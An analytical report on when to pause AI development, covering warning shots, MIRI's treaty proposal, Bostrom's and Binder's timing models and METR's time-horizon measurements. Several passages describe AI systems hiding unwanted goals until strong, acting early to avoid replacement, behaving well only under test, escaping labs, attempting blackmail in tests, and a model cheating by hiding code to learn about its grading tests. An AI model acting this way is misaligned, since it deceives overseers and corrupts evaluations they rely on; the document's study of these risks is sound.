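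Yudkowsky did not expect clearer warning signs to lead to better decisions. He described a "law of continued failure", under which an institution that has handled a problem very badly will not suddenly handle it well after the next warning. He argued that an institution capable of that would probably not have made such a serious mistake in the first place.

Nine years later, his prediction has held up only in part. Hundreds of prominent people signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, and tens of thousands signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. It is now much easier to express alarm about AI without embarrassment. But experts still disagree about how close the danger is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, cites independent experts whose median estimates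 for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033. Someone planning a late pause could use this disagreement to justify waiting a little longer.

Another LessWrong reader of the essay suggested creating an alarm. People react to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, so perhaps they could also learn to react to an AI advance chosen beforehand, even a fairly arbitrary one. A conditional pause works on the same principle. It could avoid Yudkowsky's problem if governments agreed early on which advance would trigger the pause and rehearsed their response, but when that advance came, critics could still argue that it did not mean what everyone had expected.

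### Whether a disaster would change people's minds

Many supporters of waiting expect a warning shot, a harmful but survivable AI incident that persuades people of a larger danger. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares discussed this in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They thought a warning shot might happen but advised against relying on one.

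One reason to pause early is that the most dangerous systems might hide their intentions. Suppose training has left a system with a goal its developers never wanted. While the system is weak, any open attempt to pursue that goal will fail, and the developers will retrain it or shut it down. A system that could work this out would do better to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. The developers might therefore see clumsy misbehaviour from weaker models, then good behaviour from stronger ones, and conclude that they had fixed the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares also noted that companies usually respond to bad behaviour by retraining the model until it becomes rare, without finding the cause, which could remove the visible signs of an unwanted goal but leave the goal in place.

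They concluded that any disaster people survived would almost certainly come from a much less capable system, and that people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

*Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post on the EA Forum, gives a reason to expect more warnings. Developers now retrain and replace their models frequently, so they might change a model's goals before it is strong enough to take over. The model would then have a reason to act early, even with a poor chance of success, and people would see the attempt if it failed. This applies only to models that can foresee their own replacement and that prefer a poor chance to none.

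Smaller warnings have already occurred. Yudkowsky and Soares listed AI systems that had cheated on programming problems, tried to blackmail people in tests, and tried to escape from laboratory servers. They described the public response as "a collective shrug", partly because these things had happened rarely and in artificial settings. One of Grace's readers was more hopeful and expected stronger warnings as companies deployed AI agents throughout the economy. A series of increasingly serious incidents might persuade people when a single incident would not. It might also get them used to such incidents, as Yudkowsky and Soares feared.

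Even a clear warning might achieve little. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Soares pointed out that governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after COVID. Only a few researchers wanted to do that work, whereas AI development had enormous commercial backing. He thought anyone who expected governments to act sensibly after an AI disaster had to explain why governments would listen to good advice more readily than they had in 2021.

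The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that COVID was only one example, and that a government can fail at one problem and succeed at a harder one. He suggested that this left perhaps a 10 percent chance that governments would act sensibly on AI. Others, including the safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, had mainly hoped that a warning shot would change how AI companies behave.

In replies to Soares, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen roughly estimated the probability of each step in the chain of events. Lifland gave a 75 percent chance of at least one warning shot, a 50 percent chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, a 35 percent chance that they would have enough influence to carry it out, and a 5 percent chance that the plan would then prevent a catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give about 0.7 percent. Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below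 10 percent. If one came, he thought it 80 percent likely that AI researchers would put much more effort into safety, and 70 percent likely that this would be enough. His figures give an overall chance below 5.6 percent, which is at most about eight times Lifland's.

Lifland and Larsen both wrote quickly and treated their numbers as guesses. Lifland thought warning shots were likely but would rarely save the world, while Larsen thought they were unlikely but would be very effective. Neither estimate would justify a plan that depended entirely on a warning shot. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a LessWrong post, considers pandemics caused by AI, military accidents and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and also finds it quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an adequate response.

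Yudkowsky and Soares accepted that a disaster might help people who were already prepared. The government of Iraq had little to do with the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the United States overthrew it afterwards because some American officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. A minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way if enough officials already wanted one.

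### Why MIRI wants a long halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want a pause to be long as well as early. They and their colleagues at MIRI expect that making a superintelligent system safe could take decades, so they doubt that a pause of a few months would be enough, whenever it came. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI originally worked on technical safety research and began moving towards policy and public communication in 2023.

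In their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compared AI developers with the engineers who investigated the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. The engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and change the design. AI developers cannot explain a model's misbehaviour in this way, because training sets billions of internal values that nobody can read. If researchers cannot explain a model's failures, seeing more failures during a late pause may not teach them how to build a safe system.

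The experiments by Chen and colleagues show that AI agents can do some safety work much faster than this suggests. But MIRI is mainly concerned with problems that appear only in systems powerful enough to prevent people from correcting them. Scher and colleagues did not expect developers to solve these problems in time, because developers had failed at easier tasks, such as stopping users from tricking models into breaking their rules.

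Much of the disagreement with Carl Shulman is about how long the work will take. Six well-timed months would be half of what a developer needs if it needs a year of research on nearly dangerous models, but less than 2 percent of what the world needs if the work takes thirty years. MIRI's view would therefore give little reason to accept extra danger for better timing. Someone who expects the work to take a year or two could reject MIRI's conclusion and still agree that governments need a long time to arrange a pause.

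Scher and colleagues proposed a coalition, led by the United States and China, that could halt development for decades if necessary. It would ban training runs that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those that used more than 10^22. Owners of more than 16 high-end AI chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The coalition would also restrict research on better training methods. These measures would begin before AI could automate AI research.

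Developers had already used about four times the limit of 10^24 operations to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and because they expected better training methods to weaken the limit before the agreement took effect. If methods became three times as efficient every year, for example, then after a two-year delay a developer could do as much with 10^24 operations as it can now do with 9 × 10^24.

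Delay could also make the agreement harder to enforce. The coalition could now find most AI chips because few companies make them and developers need thousands to train a leading model. Scher and colleagues warned that chips might spread more widely, more companies might learn to make them, and AI might start to speed up its own development. They believed their plan would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but admitted that the political will did not yet exist, so they included a version that governments could adopt in stages.

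They had little confidence in pauses that covered only some countries. They estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next closest competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Whether governments could stop AI quickly

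Some of Grace's readers thought she had exaggerated how long it would take to put a pause in place. One pointed to the controls that the US government had recently placed on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, as evidence that the government could act fast. This reader agreed that people should work on a pause as soon as possible, but thought that building political will would take most of the time. After that, the reader argued, the government could tell the largest American companies to stop and work out the details later. The reader guessed that this would get 80 percent of the way to a proper pause.

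A rough stop of this kind would greatly reduce the stopping distance in the United States. If it took three months to arrange and time horizons doubled every four months, the time horizons of American models would grow by a factor of about 1.7 before the stop, instead of 64 if development continued until a treaty took effect after 24 months. But companies elsewhere would continue. If the nearest Chinese company were six months behind and kept up the same pace until the treaty took effect, its models would by then have a time horizon about 23 times as long as that of the best American models when the talks began. The overshoot could still be large, though much smaller than if nobody had stopped early.

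The true figure might be lower, because Chinese companies might slow down if they had no new American models to copy. A stop by the United States might also persuade China to reach an agreement sooner, and the American government could threaten to restart development if China refused. The nuclear test ban is a partial precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 as their talks opened, almost five years before they signed a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, so a rough stop can fail if a treaty takes too long.

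Other readers doubted that governments would stop in time. If governments waited for an emergency, the dangerous system might already exist, but acting earlier would again require a slow debate about whether a pause was needed and how it should work. A rough stop is most useful if governments can agree to it before an emergency, and getting that agreement requires much of the early campaigning that Grace wanted.

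Pausing too early also has risks. One reader thought that a badly designed early pause was as likely to reduce the chance of a later one as to increase it. If the United States paused alone while the immediate danger was low, China might catch up, and industry lobbyists could correctly say that the pause had done little for safety. Another reader argued that the government's restrictions on new models in 2026 already amounted to a pause, and predicted that nobody would use it to produce anything valuable for AI safety.

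The prediction that the time would be wasted is a serious objection to a pause with no plan for using it. Researchers could still study existing models, and governments could build the inspection system that a longer agreement would need, but neither would happen automatically. Supporters would also struggle to show that an early pause had worked, because the absence of a disaster would not show whether the pause had prevented one or had been unnecessary. One reader sympathetic to a pause thought it would have no chance politically unless its supporters first set out what would cause governments to extend or end it.

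## Formal models of when to stop

The arguments so far have mostly left out the harm a pause does by delaying AI's benefits. While developers hold back, people keep dying of diseases that better AI might have cured, and the world stays exposed to wars and pandemics that it might have prevented. Several researchers have built mathematical models that weigh this harm against the safety gained by waiting. Most of the models are about when a pause should end. Applying them to when a pause should start requires an added assumption about which months of safety research achieve the most.

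### The simplest trade-off

Suppose a developer could release a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, at any time. If the release goes well, the system removes the other dangers people face, but if it goes badly, everyone dies. While the developer waits, people face a background death rate of m a year, and safety research lowers P, the chance that a release would go badly, at a proportional rate of r a year.

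To benefit, a person has to live through the wait and then survive the release. After t years, the chance of doing both is

e^(−mt) × (1 − P)

A slightly longer wait shrinks the first factor at the proportional rate m. It raises the second at the proportional rate rP/(1 − P), because P falls by rP a year. Waiting is worthwhile for as long as the gain exceeds the loss, so the best moment to release comes when rP/(1 − P) = m, which rearranges to

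P = m/(m + r)

If people have 40 years left on average, m is about 2.5 percent a year. With r at 50 percent a year, the best moment comes when P has fallen to 0.025/0.525, or 4.8 percent. A risk that starts at 20 percent takes ln(0.2/0.048)/0.5, or about 2.9 years, to fall that far.

The rule comes from a 2021 model by Damon Binder. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), lists it among the forerunners of its own model. Binder considered humanity as a whole, so his m was the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. He assumed that people could build the system at any time, that a well-behaved system would permanently end all other threats, and that a badly behaved one would cause extinction. The only aim was to maximise the chance of the good outcome. If other causes carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year and AI risk falls by 10 percent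 a year, the acceptable risk at release is about 1 percent.

The acceptable risk and the length of the wait depend heavily on which deaths m counts. In the first example, with the assumptions about the AI unchanged, replacing the 2.5 percent death rate of individuals with a 0.1 percent chance of extinction lowers the acceptable risk from 4.8 percent to 0.2 percent and lengthens the wait from 2.9 years to 9.2.

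Binder also noticed that in a race, a government that fears destruction in a war has a larger m than humanity does, so it would accept a higher risk when releasing a system. Publishing a safety technique could then make the world more dangerous if it lowered the risk just enough for such a government to release its system at once.

### Life expectancy with and without superintelligence

Bostrom wrote some of the best-known early work on extinction risk from AI, but his 2026 paper mostly favours speed. He took a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, so he compared superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, where refusing it is also dangerous.

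He assumed that people have 40 years left on average, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence went well, he supposed, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties. That is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Releasing the system immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, then raises life expectancy if

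(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. When a reader objected to the 97 percent figure, Bostrom replied that it was only the level of risk below which life expectancy rises, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading.

He then allowed for waiting. The best moment to release is almost the same as under Binder's rule, with a small correction because people still die occasionally after a success. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

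| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 95% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The paper's formula gives 31.4 years for the top right corner of the table. The original table has 14.3, a mistake that a reader found by rerunning the model. A yearly fall of 50 percent here means that the risk halves each year. This is slightly faster than r = 50 percent in the earlier example, so the wait from 20 percent is 2.6 years instead of 2.9.

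The best wait is longest when the risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. Fast research soon lowers the risk enough to release the system, while very slow research makes waiting hardly worthwhile unless the risk is extreme. MIRI expects both near-certain disaster and slow research. If the risk starts at 99 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait is 35.5 years, so even a model based only on the lifespans of people now alive can support a pause of decades. But the planner would then release a system with a 69 percent chance of killing everyone, which MIRI would never accept.

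In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, then drops to 6.7 years if life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now. If people are also moderately averse to gambling with their lives, the best wait is 8.4 years, and the risk at release is still 20.6 percent.

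### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

If research lowers the risk at the same proportional rate every year, the model gives no reason to save a pause for later. Bostrom supplied one by assuming that the rate changes once AGI exists. In Phase 1, before AGI, researchers have only weaker systems to study, and the risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year. Phase 2 begins when developers have AGI but have not yet released it. It has four parts:

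- Phase 2a lasts 0.3 years (3.6 months). Researchers can finally test and adjust the real system, and the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year.
- Phase 2b lasts one year. The easiest work is done, but AI tools still help, and the rate is 25 percent.
- Phase 2c lasts five years, at 5 or 10 percent a year.
- Phase 2d continues indefinitely at 2 percent a year, as researchers work on the most basic problems.

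At these rates, a risk of 20 percent at the start of Phase 2 would fall to 13.9 percent in the first 3.6 months and to 10.5 percent a year later. Another five years at the slower Phase 2c rate would bring it only to 8.1 percent.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10 percent a year in both Phase 1 and Phase 2c. If a release today would carry a 20 percent risk, the best pause after AGI arrives is 3.6 months. The best pause is 1.3 years for a 50 percent risk and 4.5 years for a 95 percent risk.

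He then let the planner shorten Phase 1 as well. With the same 20 percent starting risk, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and release it. If AGI instead arrives on schedule, it is released after 5.3 years with a risk of about 8.2 percent. The faster plan raises the risk to 10.5 percent but brings the release forward by four years, and roughly one in ten people now alive would otherwise die in that time. Even at a starting risk of 50 percent, the best release date is almost a year before AGI would have arrived on schedule.

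Bostrom summed up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It is a mathematical version of the late pause, but with a large difference in timing. Bostrom's pause starts only after developers have built AGI, whereas Carl Shulman wanted the extra time while AI was automating AI research.

### How far the phases determine the answer

Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. These pauses end with Phases 2a, 2b and 2c respectively, when the assumed rate of progress drops suddenly.

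Binder's rule explains the pattern. With m at 2.5 percent, the acceptable risk is about 2 percent during Phase 2a, 8 percent during 2b, 33 percent during the slower version of 2c and 55 percent during 2d. A planner whose system still has a 15 percent risk at the end of Phase 2b should therefore release it that day, because waiting is no longer worthwhile at the Phase 2c rate. If AGI is available immediately, the rule gives the same pauses as the full model for six of the paper's seven starting risks. For the seventh, 80 percent, its pause is about three months shorter.

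The length of the pause therefore depends mainly on the assumed length of each phase. Bostrom gave plausible reasons to expect a burst of safety progress once researchers have the real system, but no measurements of its size or duration. Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that AI can speed up some safety work, though only on faults that researchers can already test for.

Removing the burst changes the advice. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, a 20 percent risk would fall to 11.8 percent by the time AGI arrived. If the risk then kept falling at only 10 percent a year, the acceptable level would be about 19 percent, so the planner would release AGI without a pause. Reaching AGI early would also bring no safety gain. Bostrom advised readers not to dwell on the exact numbers and told one of them that the models mainly illustrate how different assumptions lead to different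 conclusions.

The leading developer may also be unable to pause for as long as the tables suggest. Bostrom was fairly positive about the front-runner using up its lead at this stage, because this needs no new regulator and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he put the current lead at a few months, which might cover Phase 2a. A pause of 1.3 years would probably need an agreement between companies or countries, which they would have to start arranging well before AGI existed.

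### Danger before the release

In all of these versions, catastrophe can happen only on release, so an AGI in the laboratory is harmless however long it stays there. Many pessimists would reject the model because they expect a sufficiently capable system to deceive its developers or escape. They think a pause that starts after AGI exists would come too late.

A rough way to include their worry is to add a yearly chance of escape, h, to the background death rate, on the assumption that an escape would kill everyone. The acceptable risk at release becomes

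P = (m + h)/(m + h + r)

Suppose h is 10 percent a year and the risk at the start of Phase 2 is 20 percent. The best pause shrinks from 1.3 years to 3.6 months, because keeping the system in the laboratory is now dangerous too. The total chance of disaster from AI, counting both escape and release, rises from 10.5 percent to about 16.5 percent. Safety work done before AGI carries no risk of escape, so including that risk makes hurrying through Phase 1 less attractive. If the danger of escape is large enough, a long pause should come before AGI.

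Bostrom also thought that systems close to AGI were more likely to raise death rates than to lower them, for instance by helping people make biological weapons or by provoking a war. In his model, doubling the death rate during Phase 2 shortens one pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. He took this as a reason to keep pauses short once such systems exist. It could equally be a reason to pause before they exist, but he did not model a pause in Phase 1.

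Economists have also modelled dangers that last for years. Bostrom summarised a 2024 model by Charles Jones in which AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant chance of extinction each year society runs it. How long society should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Society should also accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, faster growth could improve the chance of long-run survival. Rich societies spend more on safety, so faster growth could shorten the most dangerous period even if it makes the near future riskier.

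### Learning from tests

Bostrom also built a version in which the planner, unlike in the models so far, starts out unsure how dangerous the system is. When AGI first exists, the risk could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, all equally likely. Researchers run a safety test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk fails the test 30 percent of the time. After each result, the planner updates the probabilities and decides whether to release the system or keep working.

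If AGI is available immediately, the first test comes about two months into Phase 2, when the average risk has fallen from 50 percent to 40. A pass lowers the planner's estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. One test therefore gives the planner a good deal of information about whether a system is terrible, but little about whether the risk is 10 percent or 20.

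Tests can lengthen or shorten the pause. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10 percent a year, they lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to 3.0 years and lower the average risk at release from 15.1 percent to 11.5 percent. In a similar scenario where AGI is already available, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 years, and the risk at release rises from 15.4 percent to 16.9 percent. The planner still gains, because systems that keep passing reach the public sooner.

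This is a good argument for a conditional pause over one of fixed length. It does not settle when the pause should begin, since testing starts only after the planner has built AGI, a step the planner cannot undo. The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail more often and that each test gives fresh evidence. A system that recognised tests and behaved well in them would pass every time, and each pass would make the planner more confident. Bostrom added that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

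### Whose lives count

Critics objected most strongly to the person-affecting view. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit wrote that ordinary people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or the world's survival. Another reader argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

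Bostrom replied that he did not think this view was correct overall, but that it could be part of a more complicated view and it was worth working out what each part implied. He argued that people's concern for their children favours waiting and their concern for their parents favours speed, so the two might roughly cancel out. He thought the wish for humanity to continue belonged in a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never write. He also thought that governments act more as if they care about their current citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live.

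One reader tested how much the results depend on ignoring future generations. With a 20 percent starting risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait for people now alive is about eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The reader supposed that people now alive would give up 10 percent of this for the sake of future generations. They could then wait 11 years and still expect to live 1,008 years. By my arithmetic, the longer wait would cut the risk of extinction at release from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

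This is more damaging than a disagreement about ethics, because it shows that life expectancy hardly changes over a wide range of release dates. The best wait in the model can be eight months, but people who waited ten years longer would lose little by the model's own measure. The reader found that people willing to give up half of their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case in the table.

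Ordinary medicine might also lengthen lives. If, as soon as AGI existed, death rates fell to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, one of his 6.3-year pauses would lengthen to 18 years, or to nearly 34 if people also discounted the future less. A reader complained that he never estimated how likely such medical progress was. Bostrom replied without an estimate but agreed that such progress would justify a longer wait. He suggested that AI short of superintelligence might help bring it about, and saw this as another reason to pause as late as possible.

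### One planner for everybody

The models have a single planner who chooses for the whole world, but individuals would want the release at very different times. Under the simple rule, with r at 50 percent and a starting risk of 20 percent, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want the release after about four months, when the risk is 17 percent. Someone who expects another 60 years should want to wait more than three and a half years, until the risk is about 3 percent.

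Bostrom argued that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and often cannot wait, so a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster. But averaging people's interests does not give anyone a right to impose the gamble. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thought that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

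Kulveit had similarly pointed out that in the comparison with surgery, a planner rather than the patient decides whether to operate. Bostrom answered that a patient normally makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks. He thought people could study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't answer Haggstrom's question about consent.

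Haggstrom also worried that policymakers would treat the paper as support for racing ahead, while Bostrom could say that he had only worked out the consequences of one moral view. The paper does state that it supports no particular policy on its own. When Kulveit raised the same concern, Bostrom accepted that people might quote the paper to support racing ahead.

### How likely must an overshoot be before waiting is a mistake?

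None of these models includes an overshoot, in which developers pass the dangerous level before a planned pause takes effect. The calculation below is an illustration made for this report and does not come from any published model.

Suppose governments can pause only once, for six months. If they wait, each month of the pause achieves k = 3 times as much safety work, though nobody has measured the true value of k. Each effective month of work multiplies the risk by e^(−a), so an early pause multiplies it by e^(−6a) and a late one by e^(−18a). But there is a chance q that developers overshoot, in which case the late pause achieves nothing and the risk stays where it was. Waiting is better if

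q + (1 − q) × e^(−18a) < e^(−6a)

which means that

q < (e^(−6a) − e^(−18a))/(1 − e^(−18a))

If a is 0.05, an early pause cuts the risk by 26 percent and a successful late one by 59 percent. Waiting is then better if the chance of an overshoot is below 56 percent. If a is 0.2, the cuts are 70 and 97 percent, and the limit drops to 28 percent, because the early pause already removes most of the risk. The initial risk cancels out of the comparison, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree on these limits.

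The limits change with k as follows:

| Value of a late month compared with an early one (k) | Highest chance of overshoot, a = 0.05 | Highest chance of overshoot, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 14% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 28% | 16% |
| 3 | 56% | 28% |
| 6 | 69% | 30% |

When k is close to 1, even a small chance of overshoot makes waiting a mistake. If k is very large, so that the late months are very productive, the limit still cannot exceed e^(−6a), which is 74 percent in the first column and 30 percent in the second.

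The result also depends on the early pause ending after six months. If governments could extend it to 12 months, the limits for k = 3 would fall from 56 and 28 percent to 24 and 7 percent. If they could extend it to 18 months, an early pause would achieve as much as a late one that had no chance of overshoot, so waiting would have no advantage in this calculation. Governments could also do both if an early pause did not prevent a later one.

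Bostrom's assumptions favour waiting much more. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year before AGI, the first six months of his Phase 2 reduce it about eight times as much as six months of Phase 1. Waiting would then be better unless the chance of an overshoot was above 85 percent.

These limits assume that an overshoot only wastes the pause. If it killed everyone, the limits would also depend on the initial risk. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the highest tolerable chance of overshoot would fall from 56 percent to 7 percent for k = 3 and a = 0.05, and from 85 percent to 7 percent for Bostrom's rates. Anyone who expects an overshoot to be fatal would therefore have to be about 93 percent sure of stopping in time before choosing to wait, even if they fully accepted his burst of safety progress.

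## Whether a dangerous capability level can be located in advance

Waiting to pause makes sense only if the chance of overshooting the dangerous capability level is low enough, and nobody can judge that chance without a way to locate the level in advance. This requires defining the level precisely enough to test for it, measuring current models against it, and forecasting when a later model will cross it. A developer might measure its model accurately against a badly chosen definition, or know its model's capabilities exactly and still misjudge how soon the next one will be dangerous.

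### What counts as automating AI research

The capability level people name most often, the automation of AI research, is hard to define. In November 2026 the testing group METR published an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company gave METR data on its training runs, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

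Yet people were still running the research. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped them with their work and did little of it on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a reply in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's view that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

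Anthropic has not reached the dangerous level if that means the point at which AI does the research without people, but it may already have passed it if that means the point at which AI makes research much faster. The company's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic had apparently crossed it. McCandlish promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood.

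In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI might speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. A treaty triggered by full automation would have the same gap. Development could be moving twice as fast as before, leaving half as much time to respond, before the treaty required anyone to stop.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software and research. Training a simple classifier takes about 45 minutes, for example, and training a robust image model takes about four hours. METR then gave the same tasks to AI models and recorded which tasks each model could complete.

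As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the testers fit a logistic curve to these results. One way to write such a curve is

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and b determines how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50 percent, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

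A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent has a horizon of three hours at 80 percent and only about seven minutes at 99 percent. A company that wants to replace an engineer may care most about the 99 percent horizon. Someone trying to break into a computer network can fail many times and needs to succeed only once, so even the 50 percent horizon could understate the danger.

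Measured time horizons have grown rapidly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and Opus 4.6 had completed some of the hardest available. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

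The top of that interval is about 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the interval covers about 15 months of progress, and a government relying on this one measurement would not know where in that range it was.

### Running out of long tasks

The next leading model was even harder to measure. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", about the longest its tests could measure. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

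Then METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got three incompatible results. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate answers that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

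| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because discarding the cheating left METR with no data for several of its longest tasks. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of what the model could do.

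Smaller changes in method matter much less. In March, METR (2026) examined errors in its estimates of how long people take to do each task. Using one approach, it estimated that correcting these errors would lower the leading models' time horizons by about 30 percent, though it could not rule out a reduction of 60 percent or none at all. If horizons double every four months, a 30 percent reduction equals only about two months of progress.

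Changing the tasks had a more lasting effect. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Although no model had changed, a forecaster waiting for a 64-fold increase in the horizon (six doublings) would then expect it four months sooner.

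Tests of hacking ability have had similar problems. The British government's AI Security Institute shortened its estimate of how long models' abilities on cyber tasks take to double, and by May 2026 new models had exceeded even the faster trend. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest of the company's danger levels, in cyber. On 1 September it confirmed that the model had. A government waiting for OpenAI to identify the level would have had less than four weeks between the first public warning and the confirmation.

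### Tidy tests and messy work

A time horizon is also a poor guide to performance on work unlike the tasks used to measure it. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because the models had poor vision. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

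Even within software, the tests may exaggerate what models can do at work. Testers need tasks with a clear goal and an answer they can check automatically, but ordinary projects often have unclear goals, involve other people and change along the way. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google and found that AI systems completed much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark suggested. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

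METR has tried to measure research ability differently. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget. METR tested this with a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people spent about $2,500 on each 1 percent improvement in speed, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an entry from March 2026.

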